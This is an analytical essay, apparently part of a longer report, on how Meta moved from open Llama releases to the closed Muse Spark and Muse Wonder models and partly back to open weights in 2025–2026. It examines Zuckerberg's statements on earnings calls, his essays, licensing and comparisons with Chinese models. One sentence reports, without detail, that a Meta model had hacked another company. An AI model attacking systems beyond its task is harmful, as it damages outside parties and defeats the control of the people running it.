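In the spring of 2025 Zuckerberg was still arguing for open models, but his argument no longer depended on Llama being the best of them. On 29 April he spoke on stage with Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of the data software company Databricks, at LlamaCon, Meta's first conference for Llama developers. He said part of the value of open source was being able to "mix and match". If DeepSeek or Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models, did something better than Llama, developers could combine that strength with the strengths of other models. He thought open models would eventually overtake closed ones this way.

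This is a good reason for developers to want open models, but a weaker one for Meta to supply them. The advantages Zuckerberg had described to investors in February 2024 came from other companies building on Llama specifically. A developer who builds mostly on Qwen doesn't help make Llama a standard, and any resulting tools will suit Alibaba's models first.

Zuckerberg discussed distillation with Nadella, and both men saw it as one of the main uses of a large open model. A company that could not afford to run the largest Llama every day might still rent enough machines to train a small model from it. Meta itself had used its unreleased Behemoth model to help train the smaller Llama 4 models.

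Meta also presented control as a selling point. It announced a free, limited preview of a Llama API. Customers who adapted a model through the API could take the weights and run them elsewhere, whereas a customer who adapts a closed model normally has to keep renting it from its developer.

At the same event, Meta launched a standalone app for its assistant, Meta AI. It had shown the app in advance to the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*. When Patel interviewed Zuckerberg again that week and asked what had changed, Zuckerberg began with Meta AI, which had almost a billion monthly users. He was most excited about personalising it with what Meta knew from people's feeds, profiles and friends, information that doesn't come with a downloaded model.

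### Llama 4 and the new laboratory

LlamaCon took place three weeks after Meta released Llama 4. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, recalls that critics widely panned the model as a dud and accused Meta of cheating on benchmarks in two ways. Meta admitted that it had published scores from special versions of the model, tuned for particular tests, that did better than the version it released. It denied that it had trained the model on the test questions, and a Meta executive wrote at the time that this accusation was "simply not true" (Fortune, 2026).

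Open weights made the first problem easier to find, because anyone could download the released model and compare its performance with the advertised scores. Zuckerberg had presented outside scrutiny as a benefit to Meta, but in April 2025 it mostly embarrassed the company. Meta could have avoided this by publishing the released model's scores.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had delayed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, until the autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. On 14 July The New York Times reported that senior members of Meta's new AI laboratory had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. Meta responded that its position on open source had not changed.

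That laboratory was Meta Superintelligence Labs. In June Meta had paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work. According to Kahn, Wang and Zuckerberg then offered researchers at rival laboratories pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

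Until early 2024, Zuckerberg told investors that openness helped Meta recruit. During this hiring campaign, he gave other reasons why people were eager to join. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he cited the computing power each researcher would have and the chance to put models in front of billions of people, but didn't mention openness. Openness may still have attracted some recruits, but Meta had found other ways to compete for the people it wanted most, many of whom came from companies that kept their models closed.

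### The letter and the call of 30 July 2025

On the morning of that call, Zuckerberg published a short letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He used "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, and he told investors the same day that it was "now in sight". He wrote that other companies wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work, while Meta wanted to give each person a superintelligence of their own. He believed in sharing the benefits as widely as possible, but wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". That was the letter's only mention of open source, though he had devoted an entire letter to the case for open models a year earlier.

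That afternoon Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked Zuckerberg whether his thinking had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and sought greater returns on its spending. Zuckerberg replied that it had not "particularly changed". He said Meta had always opened some of its models and not others, and would go on producing leading open ones. He then described two trends that might lead Meta to hold models back. Some models were becoming so big that they were "just not practical for a lot of other people to use", so Meta would have to "wrestle with" whether sharing them was useful or was "primarily helping competitors". As AI approached real superintelligence, it would also raise a different set of safety concerns.

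Zuckerberg therefore gave readers of the letter one reason for caution and investors three. Shareholders had much more reason than the public to care whether Meta helped its competitors. Safety was the reason he gave most consistently, since he gave it to both audiences on the same day and had given it to investors and to Patel long before. The competitive reason is credible because it is unflattering to a company that had said it wanted everyone to share in AI, so he had little to gain from inventing it.

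Zuckerberg's safety reason for withholding models changed in July 2025. Earlier he had cited capabilities or behaviour that Meta could at least test for in a particular model. Now he cited the approach of superintelligence, which depends on a forecast. The new reason was also hard to reconcile with the 2024 letter's claim that openness makes AI safer. If that claim is right, it is a reason to open very capable models too, and he did not say at what point it would stop applying.

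Meta's claim that some models were too large for others to run was new, and it is the hardest of its reasons to reconcile with what it had said before. Most developers couldn't run the largest Llama 3.1 model on their own equipment either, but Meta said in July 2024 that other companies would host it and developers would distil it. Zuckerberg had made the point about distillation at LlamaCon only three months before this call. Behemoth was much bigger and would have taken up close to four terabytes of memory at the usual two bytes per weight. That raises the cost of hosting and distilling a model but makes neither impossible, and a bigger model is usually a better one to distil from.

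By July 2025, Zuckerberg thought that releasing a model might mainly benefit competitors. Meta had worried about this before but had handled it through licence terms, and in his 2024 letter Zuckerberg had argued that any one release gave away little in such a close race. The two views can be reconciled if a company gives away more when it is ahead. Meta was not ahead in July 2025, but it was spending as though it soon would be. It expected capital expenditure of $66 billion to $72 billion that year, about $30 billion more than the year before, and Zuckerberg wanted its next generation of models to "push the frontier in the next year or so".

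The arguments about size and competition are most persuasive together. If only a handful of companies can run a model, ordinary developers gain little from its release, and most of the companies that gain are Meta's rivals. This would have been a reasonable case for withholding Behemoth, but it is much less persuasive for a model that many hosting companies could serve.

Zuckerberg was right that Meta had never opened everything. In June 2023, it withheld Voicebox, a model for generating speech, because of the risk of misuse. But Anmuth had asked about the policy Meta was famous for, which concerned its main language models. Meta had released every one of those since Llama 2 except Behemoth. Zuckerberg's answer was consistent with both keeping a few specialised models private and keeping Meta's best general model private, so investors could not tell which he intended.

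### The language outlives the policy

On the same call, Zuckerberg said that Meta was making good progress on Llama 4.1 and 4.2 and, in parallel, on a new generation of models. Meta never released either update. Zuckerberg kept talking about open source for a little longer. In his prepared remarks in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he said that "our approach of advancing open source AI" meant everyone would benefit when Meta innovated.

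That sentence was not false, since Meta was still releasing open research models such as DINOv3, an image model it had published in August. But it came in a passage about making Meta the leading frontier laboratory, so a listener would naturally have taken it to include the models that laboratory was building. The first of those models was closed, and there is no public record of whether Meta had already decided this in October.

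Open source then disappeared from Zuckerberg's prepared remarks, while his answers about selling access to models became gradually warmer.

| Call | Open source in Zuckerberg's prepared remarks | Selling access to models or computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2025 | Not mentioned, though he discussed it when asked | Li says Meta is "not really thinking about external use cases" for its infrastructure |
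| 29 October 2025 | "Our approach of advancing open source AI" | Outsiders ask for an API or computing power "almost every week"; Meta has not done that yet |
| 28 January 2026 | Not mentioned | Meta is interested in business beyond advertising and will say more later |
| 29 April 2026 | Not mentioned | Zuckerberg is "not against having an API", but it is not the main focus |
| 29 July 2026 | Not mentioned, though he discussed it when asked | Meta has a public API and sees "a large enterprise opportunity" |

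In his October remark about an API, Zuckerberg probably meant a full commercial service, since Meta had announced the Llama API preview six months earlier. One premise of the 2024 letter was that selling access to models was not Meta's business. That stopped being true between October 2025 and July 2026, which would give Meta a financial motive for keeping its models closed, though Zuckerberg never gave revenue as a reason on any of these calls.

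Zuckerberg's silence about open source on Meta's January earnings call, *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), is weak evidence of a decision, because he was reluctant to discuss the new models at all. He apologised in advance for answers that might be "somewhat unfulfilling", since Meta was six months into rebuilding its AI work and had nothing to show yet. His last answer is more informative. Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked how much Meta needed a leading general-purpose model of its own. Zuckerberg said that Meta had to control the technology underneath its products, and he guessed that frontier AI would not always be available to everyone through an API, for reasons that were "some competitive, some safety oriented".

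Zuckerberg had given the same two reasons in July 2025 for Meta to hold back its own models. In January 2026 he expected other companies to act on them, and concluded that Meta must be able to build whatever it needed. In his 2024 letter he had used the fear of depending on a competitor to argue for openness. He now used it to argue for owning a frontier model, which a company can do without releasing the model to anyone else.

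### Muse Spark comes out closed

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Its announcement for the general public, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), called the model "purpose-built for Meta's products". The announcement said Meta hoped to open-source future versions but did not explain why this one was closed.

Meta's executives sounded more definite on social media than the company did in its official post. Wang wrote on X of "plans to open-source future versions", according to eWeek's *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google*, and Zuckerberg promised on Threads to release new open models. The Next Web (2026) fairly read Meta's statements as presenting the closure as temporary, but Meta had given no date or conditions for ending it.

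None of the reasons from July 2025 fits this release very well. Meta described Muse Spark as "small and fast by design" and as the first step towards bigger models. The later version that Meta opened in October 2026 had about twice as many weights as the largest Llama 3.1 model but fewer than half as many as Behemoth, and hosting companies could serve it.

Meta published its safety test results in a technical post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). In Meta's tests, the model refused dangerous requests about biological and chemical weapons, and it lacked the autonomous capability needed for the cyberattack and loss-of-control scenarios Meta had considered. The post concluded that the model fell within "safe margins" on every frontier risk Meta measured, "given its deployment context". Some of the protection in that context came from filters that a downloaded copy would lack, so the results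 do not show that releasing the weights would have been equally safe. Meta could have cited this difference as its reason for keeping the model closed, but it did not, and the post does not discuss open source.

The remaining explanation is that releasing the weights would have helped competitors. By Kahn's account, Muse Spark was competitive with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but did not beat them on every test. It led on a difficult health benchmark, but on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, it scored 89.5 percent, against 94.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rivals with better models would have had limited use for the weights, although they might have learned something from the design. Meta said its new training methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power, and it may have wanted to protect that advantage.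 But weights reveal a model's architecture much more readily than the methods and data that produced it, so releasing them would have exposed only part of what Meta had learned.

Meta also restricted access more than any of these reasons required. Kahn noted that Muse Spark was more proprietary than its rivals' paid models, because their makers sold API access to the public. A company worried only about losing its weights could have done the same at launch. Limited computing capacity, or caution about a first product, would explain the restriction better than Zuckerberg's statements about open source.

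Meta did not explain the change on its first earnings call after the launch. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg called the Muse release the company's biggest milestone of the year so far, but neither he nor Li mentioned open source, and no analyst asked about it. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) had already described the closed release as a pivot from the earlier strategy and noted that Meta's shares jumped 6 percent that day. The investors on the call seem to have been content with a strong model and willing not to raise the question of licensing.

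Zuckerberg was now describing Muse Spark as part of Meta's product. He had earlier distinguished general infrastructure, such as Llama, from the products Meta built on it. He told Gawrelski that agents get better when one company optimises everything from the data centre to the finished product, so Meta had to build frontier models as well as agents. He was pleased that Muse Spark was good at shopping, health and social content, because Meta's users wanted those things.

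### An explanation in July 2026

Zuckerberg did not give a reason until 29 July 2026, sixteen weeks after the launch. His prepared remarks in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) covered APIs, business agents and the possible sale of computing power, but not open source. He said Meta wanted to distribute superintelligence widely instead of centralising it. He had used similar language in 2024 to defend open weights, but this time he was referring to products that Meta would run for people.

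Near the end of the call, Ross Sandler of Barclays pointed out that the leaders of Meta's laboratory had been talking about returning to open source, and asked how this fitted with making money from the models. Zuckerberg said that open source was good for the world and good for Meta, since it got outsiders invested in Meta's infrastructure and brought in improvements. He said Meta had paused because an open model takes more work. Outsiders will use it for many purposes, so it has to be more well-rounded than a model built only for Meta's own use, which can be "a little more jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others. He had wanted the new team to be "uninhibited" in building the most intelligent models it could. He expected Meta to release some open models again "at some point soon" and said the company was "not dogmatic about this".

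This was a new reason, unrelated to safety, size or competitors. It is plausible for a laboratory that had to produce its first model in about nine months, and it fits the description of Muse Spark as purpose-built. It also implies a drawback to openness that Zuckerberg had rarely acknowledged. In July 2024 he told investors that outsiders' work made Llama more valuable to Meta's own products. Two years later he said that preparing a model for outsiders would have slowed Meta's own researchers down. Both could be true at different stages, since openness may help once a model is good but slow down a new team that is still trying to build one.

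The explanation was also becoming outdated by the time he gave it. Earlier that month, Meta had opened Muse Spark 1.1 to the public through an API. API customers use a model in ways its developer did not plan, as do people who download one. If Muse Spark 1.1 was well-rounded enough for API customers, jaggedness was no longer much of a reason to withhold its weights.

Gawrelski then asked why Meta needed to build a closed frontier model if good open models were spreading. Zuckerberg replied that the open ones were "not as strong as the frontier models", and that relying on other companies to keep releasing them would be risky. Two years earlier, he had predicted that Llama would lead the industry from 2025, and at LlamaCon he had expected open models to pass closed ones by borrowing from each other. He was right about the risk of relying on other companies, as Meta's own record since 2025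 illustrates.

He also gave a new explanation of how a company could release open models and still sell access to them. Somebody has to run an open model, he argued, and a company with a lot of computing power and the skill to use it efficiently can charge for doing so. This could work for Meta, though it would compete with every other host of the same weights.

### A reversal, or an exception Meta had already stated?

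Zuckerberg maintains that nothing fundamental changed. He told investors in 2025 that Meta had never opened everything, and in 2026 that it had "always basically said" it would do a mix of open and closed models. There is real evidence for this. In July 2023 and again in April 2024, he reserved the right to hold models back. One condition he gave in 2024 was that the model itself might become more of the product. A model that Meta built for its own apps, and that he praised for its skill at shopping, comes close to that description. Meta also said from the first day that it hoped to open later versions, and on 10 August 2026, twelve days after Zuckerberg had said this would happen "soon", it announced a return to open weights (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 10 August 2026).

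Both Meta's actions and its earlier statements to developers support calling it a reversal. From 2023 to 2025 "a mix" meant that Meta published the main language models behind its assistant and kept back product code and a few specialised or unfinished systems. In April 2026 Meta did not offer its main model for download. The July 2024 letter had committed Meta to open source and mentioned none of the exceptions. Journalists mostly treated this as a real commitment: Fortune described Meta as "originally committed" to open-source models, and Ars Technica called Muse Spark a "clean break" from Llama. Developers who had followed the letter's advice and invested in Llama as a long-term standard had no new Llama model to move to after April 2025, and they learned why only from an answer to a bank analyst.

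Meta's change of policy is better described as a reversal than as an exception, though the exceptions Zuckerberg had stated are a fair defence against the charge that he broke an absolute promise. The exception he stressed in 2023, and again in his 2025 letter, was danger, but Meta never claimed that Muse Spark was too dangerous to release. The commercial condition he had once mentioned to a podcaster fits the facts much better, but he did not cite it when Meta kept the model closed.

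## Why did Meta return to open weights in 2026, and what does it keep closed?

On 28 July 2026, almost two weeks before Meta released any new weights, The Wall Street Journal published an opinion article by Zuckerberg (2026), *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, which argued for wide access to AI. He wrote that the question was whether a few institutions would control superintelligence or everyone would have it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he did not want AI systems or a small group of experts to decide what was best for society. He thought wide access to powerful AI would help with some dangers, such as cyberattacks, and cited the history of open-source software as evidence. For other dangers, including biological risks, he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate. The technology site Techstrong.ai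 reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Warns Against AI Power Concentration* that he also criticised rivals for telling stories "filled with doom".

Most of this does not require open weights. Zuckerberg mentioned the article to investors the next day, and Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked him whether consumers would catch up with programmers in using AI. According to Meta's transcript, Zuckerberg replied that in five years or so billions of people would almost certainly have a personal agent, a program that works on its user's goals around the clock. Meta would run these agents itself, so everyone could have superintelligence in this sense without anyone outside Meta holding the weights.

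### The essay of August 2026

Zuckerberg published a much longer version on 10 August, the day Meta released Muse Glimmer. Nolan presented Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* as an argument for American open-source AI, and it does contain one. But PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counted only 16 uses of "open source" in 6,542 words. The passages that discuss it add up to a little over 400 words, in this order:

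| Part of the essay | What Zuckerberg says for open source | Uses of the term | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Open biological models from Biohub, a research organisation that he and his wife fund, are helping scientists | 1 | 25 words |
| Cybersecurity | More people can find weaknesses in open systems, fix them and upgrade | 1 | 50 words |
| American leadership | Open models will make up a large share of the AI the world uses, so the US and its allies should lead in them | 9 | 270 words |
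| Closing list of policies | Open source empowers people and prevents a centralisation that would harm safety and the economy | 5 | 75 words |

Zuckerberg's longest passage on open source is about American leadership, and most of it covers what the government should change. The last reason is the closest to the essay's main theme, that concentrated power is the greatest danger of AI. But he applies that theme to open source in only two sentences, one about restrictions on foreign models and another near the end.

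The 2024 letter had a section on why openness was good for Meta. The essay has no such section, and Zuckerberg does not mention outside improvements to Meta's models, lower costs, recruitment or his frustration with Apple. On 29 July he had still made the business case to investors, telling them that open source got outsiders to invest in Meta's infrastructure. But the essay was for the public and Washington, who had little reason to care whether Meta saved money.

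He was also careful about what he promised, writing that now that Meta Superintelligence Labs was up and running, "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". This matches his earlier comment to investors that preparing models for outsiders would have distracted a new team. The distraction explains why Meta had waited, but not why it wanted to release open models at all. The essay also lists open source separately from Meta's main plan for reaching people, which was to train leading models, make them easy to use, offer them free or cheaply, and build enough computing power to serve everybody.

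Meta was more specific in an interview Zuckerberg gave before the essay came out. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, the company would release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. Axios had reported in April that Meta planned to return to open releases, so the company had made the decision in principle at least four months earlier.

Some of Meta's opponents welcomed this part of the essay. Fight for the Future (2026), an American campaign group that has tried to destroy what it calls Meta's "surveillance capitalist" business, said the essay was full of ridiculous and self-serving claims, but that it unfortunately had to agree with Zuckerberg about open source. Its support suggests that the argument has merit apart from Meta's interests, but doesn't explain why Meta made the argument when it did. Nolan thought Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its recent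 models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and hoping for a political argument that would win it government support. The timing was also awkward. The headline that begins *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) goes on to note that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

### What Zuckerberg asked of Washington

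Zuckerberg's first complaint was about training data. He wrote that foreign laboratories had an advantage because American ones faced "many additional restrictions", and that US policy must reduce this friction if American open models were to lead. He named no law or court case, but he probably had copyright in mind, since authors, publishers and artists have sued most of the large American developers. Meta won one such case over Llama in June 2025, but the judge stressed that he was ruling only on the arguments those authors had made, and that others might win.

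Zuckerberg also asked the government to protect distillation. The dispute is about companies that send huge numbers of requests to a rival's API and train on the answers, not about models like Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from a model it already owned. Ars Technica reported on the day of the essay that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the US government for help against this kind of distillation by rivals. Zuckerberg wrote that models learning from other models was how the open-source ecosystem worked, and that people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe".

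Meta stood to benefit directly from this principle. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta's new laboratory was using several outside models, including Alibaba's Qwen, to help train its next one. A company that is behind its rivals gains more than they do when each can train on the others' outputs. Zuckerberg did not say whether Meta would let competitors train on the outputs of its closed models, as his principle seems to require. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, written two months later, attaches conditions to that model's outputs.

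Granting either request would help closed models as much as open ones. A looser rule on training data would make Muse Wonder cheaper to build, and Meta could distil a competitor's model into one it never released. Zuckerberg presented the requests as necessary for America to lead in open source, but the government could grant both without getting any more open models.

He opposed restrictions on foreign open models. He wrote that keeping people and companies from using the best open models, wherever they came from, would leave them with worse AI and centralise the technology. He wanted American models to win by being better. Of his requests, this one fits Meta's immediate interests least, because a ban on Chinese models would remove the strongest competition for its own, and a company that only wanted protection would have asked for one. But Meta may have wanted to keep using Chinese models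 itself, and it might also have feared that a law against Chinese open weights would lead to one against open weights in general.

He supported export controls on chips, which he said had slowed foreign laboratories and should continue. Keeping chips from China seems to conflict with publishing weights that anyone there can download. He might reconcile the two with an argument from the essay's section on biological weapons, where he wrote that governments can control physical goods more easily than they can stop knowledge from spreading. By that reasoning, chips are easier to control than weights, which spread more like knowledge. The controls also cost Meta little revenue, since it buys advanced chips and does not sell them.

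He also wanted America to build power plants and data centres faster, and warned against any policy that delayed American releases "even by a month". He proposed that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers to help secure critical systems, rather than face a fixed review period before each release.

Zuckerberg explained the hurry by writing that companies copy one another's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". In his 2024 letter, he had also described a close competition but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it, arguing that releasing any one model gave away little. If even two months matter, a company in the lead has good reason to keep its newest model closed.

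### How China became a reason for openness

Zuckerberg first brought China into his argument in the 2024 letter, when he answered an objection from people who wanted American models closed. He said Chinese espionage would defeat the attempt, and that America might lose its lead altogether through closed development. He thought the better strategy was a strong open ecosystem in which leading American companies worked closely with the government and its allies, so that they could use each advance first.

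In November 2024, Meta made Llama available to American government agencies and to contractors working on national security, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Until then, China had come up only as an objection to releasing models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, now gave it as a reason to release them. He argued that the world would probably settle on an open-source standard for AI, as it had with Linux, and that it was in the interest of America and other democracies for that standard to be American rather than Chinese.

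Meta made the announcement on a Monday, three days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on Llama. The timing made the announcement look like a reply, but Meta is unlikely to have signed up more than a dozen companies over a weekend.

Zuckerberg made the new argument to shareholders on the earnings call of 29 January 2025. Nine days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American reasoning models and was reportedly far cheaper to train. Technology shares had then fallen sharply. Zuckerberg said on the call that there would be a global open-source standard and that, for national advantage, it was important that this be an "American standard". He said the DeepSeek news had strengthened Meta's conviction that it was doing the right thing, and that DeepSeek had made several advances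 Meta hoped to adopt.

Zuckerberg had not made a national argument for Llama on the investor calls of 2023 and 2024. He may have come to believe it more strongly after R1, the first Chinese open model to worry Wall Street. It also gave him an answer for shareholders, who urgently wanted to know whether a cheap, free Chinese model had made Meta's spending pointless. If the world was going to standardise on somebody's open model, Meta had a reason to keep spending until that model was Llama.

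The argument had little influence on what Meta did next. At LlamaCon in April 2025, Zuckerberg encouraged developers to combine Llama with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which would not help establish an American standard. On 23 July the White House adopted something close to his position in its AI Action Plan, which said that open models could become global standards and that America needed leading ones founded on American values. A week later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. Meta continued to offer its existing models to friendly governments, and in September it extended the defence offer to several allies in Europe and Asia. But apart from research models such as Code World Model, a 32-billion-weight model for studying how AI writes code, it released no new open language model between April 2025 and August 2026. Meta stopped even as the government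 was backing its argument, which suggests that establishing an American standard was not a main reason for its policy.

### Testing the China argument

The Reuters report gave critics their most concrete evidence that open weights could help a rival army. Researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science, had taken an early Llama model with 13 billion weights and trained it further to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. They called the result ChatBIT and reported that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4. Reuters could not establish whether the army had put it into service.

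Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its use policy. It also said that a single outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the US in AI. Joelle Pineau, who then ran Meta's research laboratory, doubted that the researchers had achieved much, because they had used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue for the extra training.

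The first reply supports the critics' point, since a policy that an army can ignore offers no protection. The second is much stronger, and it has grown stronger because a Chinese military researcher in late 2026 can choose among Chinese open models that are better than anything Meta has released. Closing Llama in 2023 would have denied such researchers a convenient starting point for a year or two at most. However, Zuckerberg had said closure was futile because China would steal closed models, and ChatBIT does not support that reasoning, since its researchers did not need to steal anything.

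If American openness was supposed to make American models the world's standard, the lead of Chinese open models shows that three years of it had not worked. In the essay, Zuckerberg blamed restrictions on training data for holding American laboratories back. Those restrictions can explain only a small part of the problem, because American companies train their closed models under the same laws, and those models, including Muse Wonder, are the best in the world. Publishing weights may bring some extra legal risk, because outsiders can search an open model for copyrighted text that it has memorised, but Zuckerberg did not make that argument.

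A simpler explanation is that the American companies with the best models chose not to release them. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, but they were much weaker than its best models. Meta, which had been the largest American supplier of open models, released only smaller research models for sixteen months, while DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI kept publishing their main ones. Zuckerberg told investors that he had wanted a new team to work without distraction, and that explains the gap better than the reason he gave Washington.

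Some American companies have adopted Chinese models. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company was relying heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent, and he called the model very good, fast and cheap.

Airbnb's choice helps Zuckerberg's case in one respect, because it suggests that American suppliers were not meeting demand for good open models. It also gives anyone who regards Chinese models as a security risk a reason to want restrictions. Zuckerberg's objection that people would end up with worse AI is most persuasive against a general ban. It is less persuasive against a rule for federal contractors and power grids, where a government might reasonably accept a somewhat weaker model if it trusts the model's origin. Meta would probably gain customers under such a rule, but it would first have to allow them to use Muse, whose licence prohibits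 military and critical infrastructure uses. The exception Meta announced in 2024 was for Llama.

### The policy in October 2026

Meta showed how it would apply the essay when it launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full without weights on 12 October, then released Muse Spark Open three days later. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company would not say whether it would ever open a Wonder model. Wang told Fried, "We're still committed to open source," and pointed to Muse Glimmer and to technology Meta had opened for running its Muse agent on people's own hardware.

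| Model | Weights in October 2026 | What Meta had said about opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | Open since 10 August | Released with the essay |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Open since 15 October, as Muse Spark Open | Promised on 10 August |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | Would not say |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed | Would not say on 12 October; by 15 October it wanted to keep Wonder proprietary |

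In August, Meta opened Muse Glimmer, a small model it had distilled from Muse Spark. Glimmer has less than a twentieth as many weights as Muse Spark Open. Some press reports wrongly described Glimmer as nearly identical to Muse Spark, which would mean that Meta had opened its main model.

Muse Spark Open was therefore the first large model that Meta had opened since Llama 4. On the day Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, Nolan called it Meta's most advanced model on the market. By the time the weights came out, a little over nine weeks later, Meta had launched a newer Spark model and the Wonder series. The delay was longer than Meta's promise of "coming weeks" in August suggested, and Meta spent at least part of it on extra safety training. The delay also gave Meta slightly more than the two-month lead that Zuckerberg had called so valuable.

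Meta seems to release a model's weights once it has something better to sell. It has not announced this as a rule, and one large release doesn't establish a pattern. If the pattern holds, Muse Spark 1.3 should be next, and the Wonder models might follow once Meta has replaced them. Meta has refused to discuss either, so it could still do something else.

Wang gave security and performance as the reasons for keeping Wonder proprietary. The security reason is hard to reconcile with the essay, in which Zuckerberg wrote that withholding capabilities was not the long-term answer to cyberattacks. It fits better with his short-term proposals, in which he wanted companies to help the government secure critical systems against new models. On that view, Meta could hold Wonder back until defenders had caught up, but would have no security reason to keep it closed permanently. The performance reason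 is less clear. Wang may have meant that Wonder works best on Meta's own systems, or that it is too good to hand to competitors.

In 2023, Zuckerberg told investors that some future model might be too dangerous to open, but he did not say who would judge. In the essay, he gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model met them. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. This is a real change on paper, but he controls a majority of Meta's votes and can replace the directors. Their new power also covers only safety, so the board does not have to approve a decision to keep a safe model closed for commercial reasons.

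### Where Muse Spark Open stands

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date, and Lambert agreed that it was the strongest "by quite some margin". He placed it above Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but behind two other Chinese models, GLM 5.3, released in August, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July. By that ranking, Meta's open models lacked the industry-wide lead that Zuckerberg had once expected Llama to achieve.

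That was still a large improvement. Lambert estimated that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be ahead of the best Western one. He thought the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had shrunk by about half in a week. Customers who needed the best performance could previously ignore American open models, but now had reason to consider them, even though they were behind.

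Meta may not need to close the rest of the gap. Lambert has repeatedly found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and quality, even when the Chinese models come out first. A company uneasy about relying on a Chinese model might accept a slightly weaker American one. Lambert considered Muse Spark Open good enough to meet demand, which was growing quickly as hosting companies expanded and businesses looked for models they could own.

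He thought its licence was the thing most likely to hold it back, and called such terms an unnecessary strategic risk for a laboratory trying to regain users. The terms are a particular problem for the China argument because the revenue limit applies to the hosting companies through which most people will reach the model. A company that mainly wanted to spread an American standard would make things as easy as possible for those hosts. Moonshot also asks large hosts for an agreement, so Meta is no worse in this respect than one of its main Chinese rivals, but Meta is the one trying to catch up.

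Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed is harder to reconcile with the China argument. Zuckerberg wrote in August that the goal should be for American open models to be the best in the world. By Lambert's account, the Wonder models were behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks and level with the leading models from OpenAI and Google, which would put them ahead of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. Releasing Wonder could thus have made the best open-weight model in the world American, but Meta instead released an older model that was not good enough to do so.

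A reasonable defence of this choice is that Chinese laboratories would learn much more from Wonder than from Muse Spark Open, which was no better than what they already had. The essay had also warned against giving up even a short lead. Someone who cared only about American power might well keep the best model closed and open the next best. But they would have to accept a view Zuckerberg rejected in 2024, that closing a model keeps something valuable from China, at least for a while.

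### What Meta told investors in October

Meta reported its third-quarter results on 21 October, six days after it released Muse Spark Open. In the accompanying statement (Meta, 2026), Zuckerberg listed the launches of "Muse and Muse Wonder, our first frontier model" among the quarter's milestones. He included Muse Wonder, a closed model, even though it launched after the quarter ended on 30 September, but left out Muse Spark Open, which followed three days later. In *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, Veiga (2026) reported from the call with analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for the Muse agent. His story does not mention open weights, though a short wire report on earnings would leave out a lot.

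Describing Wonder as Meta's first frontier model implies that no earlier Muse model was at the frontier, including the one Meta had just opened, though Zuckerberg did not say so. If the description is correct, none of the models Meta has released for download since 2025 meets its own standard for a frontier model, and it has kept closed every model that does.

When it launched Wonder, Meta said the model would soon run in the Muse agent, first for subscribers, and would later be used to develop specialised models for all Muse users. Meta had used Muse Spark to train Glimmer in a similar way and then given Glimmer away, but it did not say it would release the models it made from Wonder.

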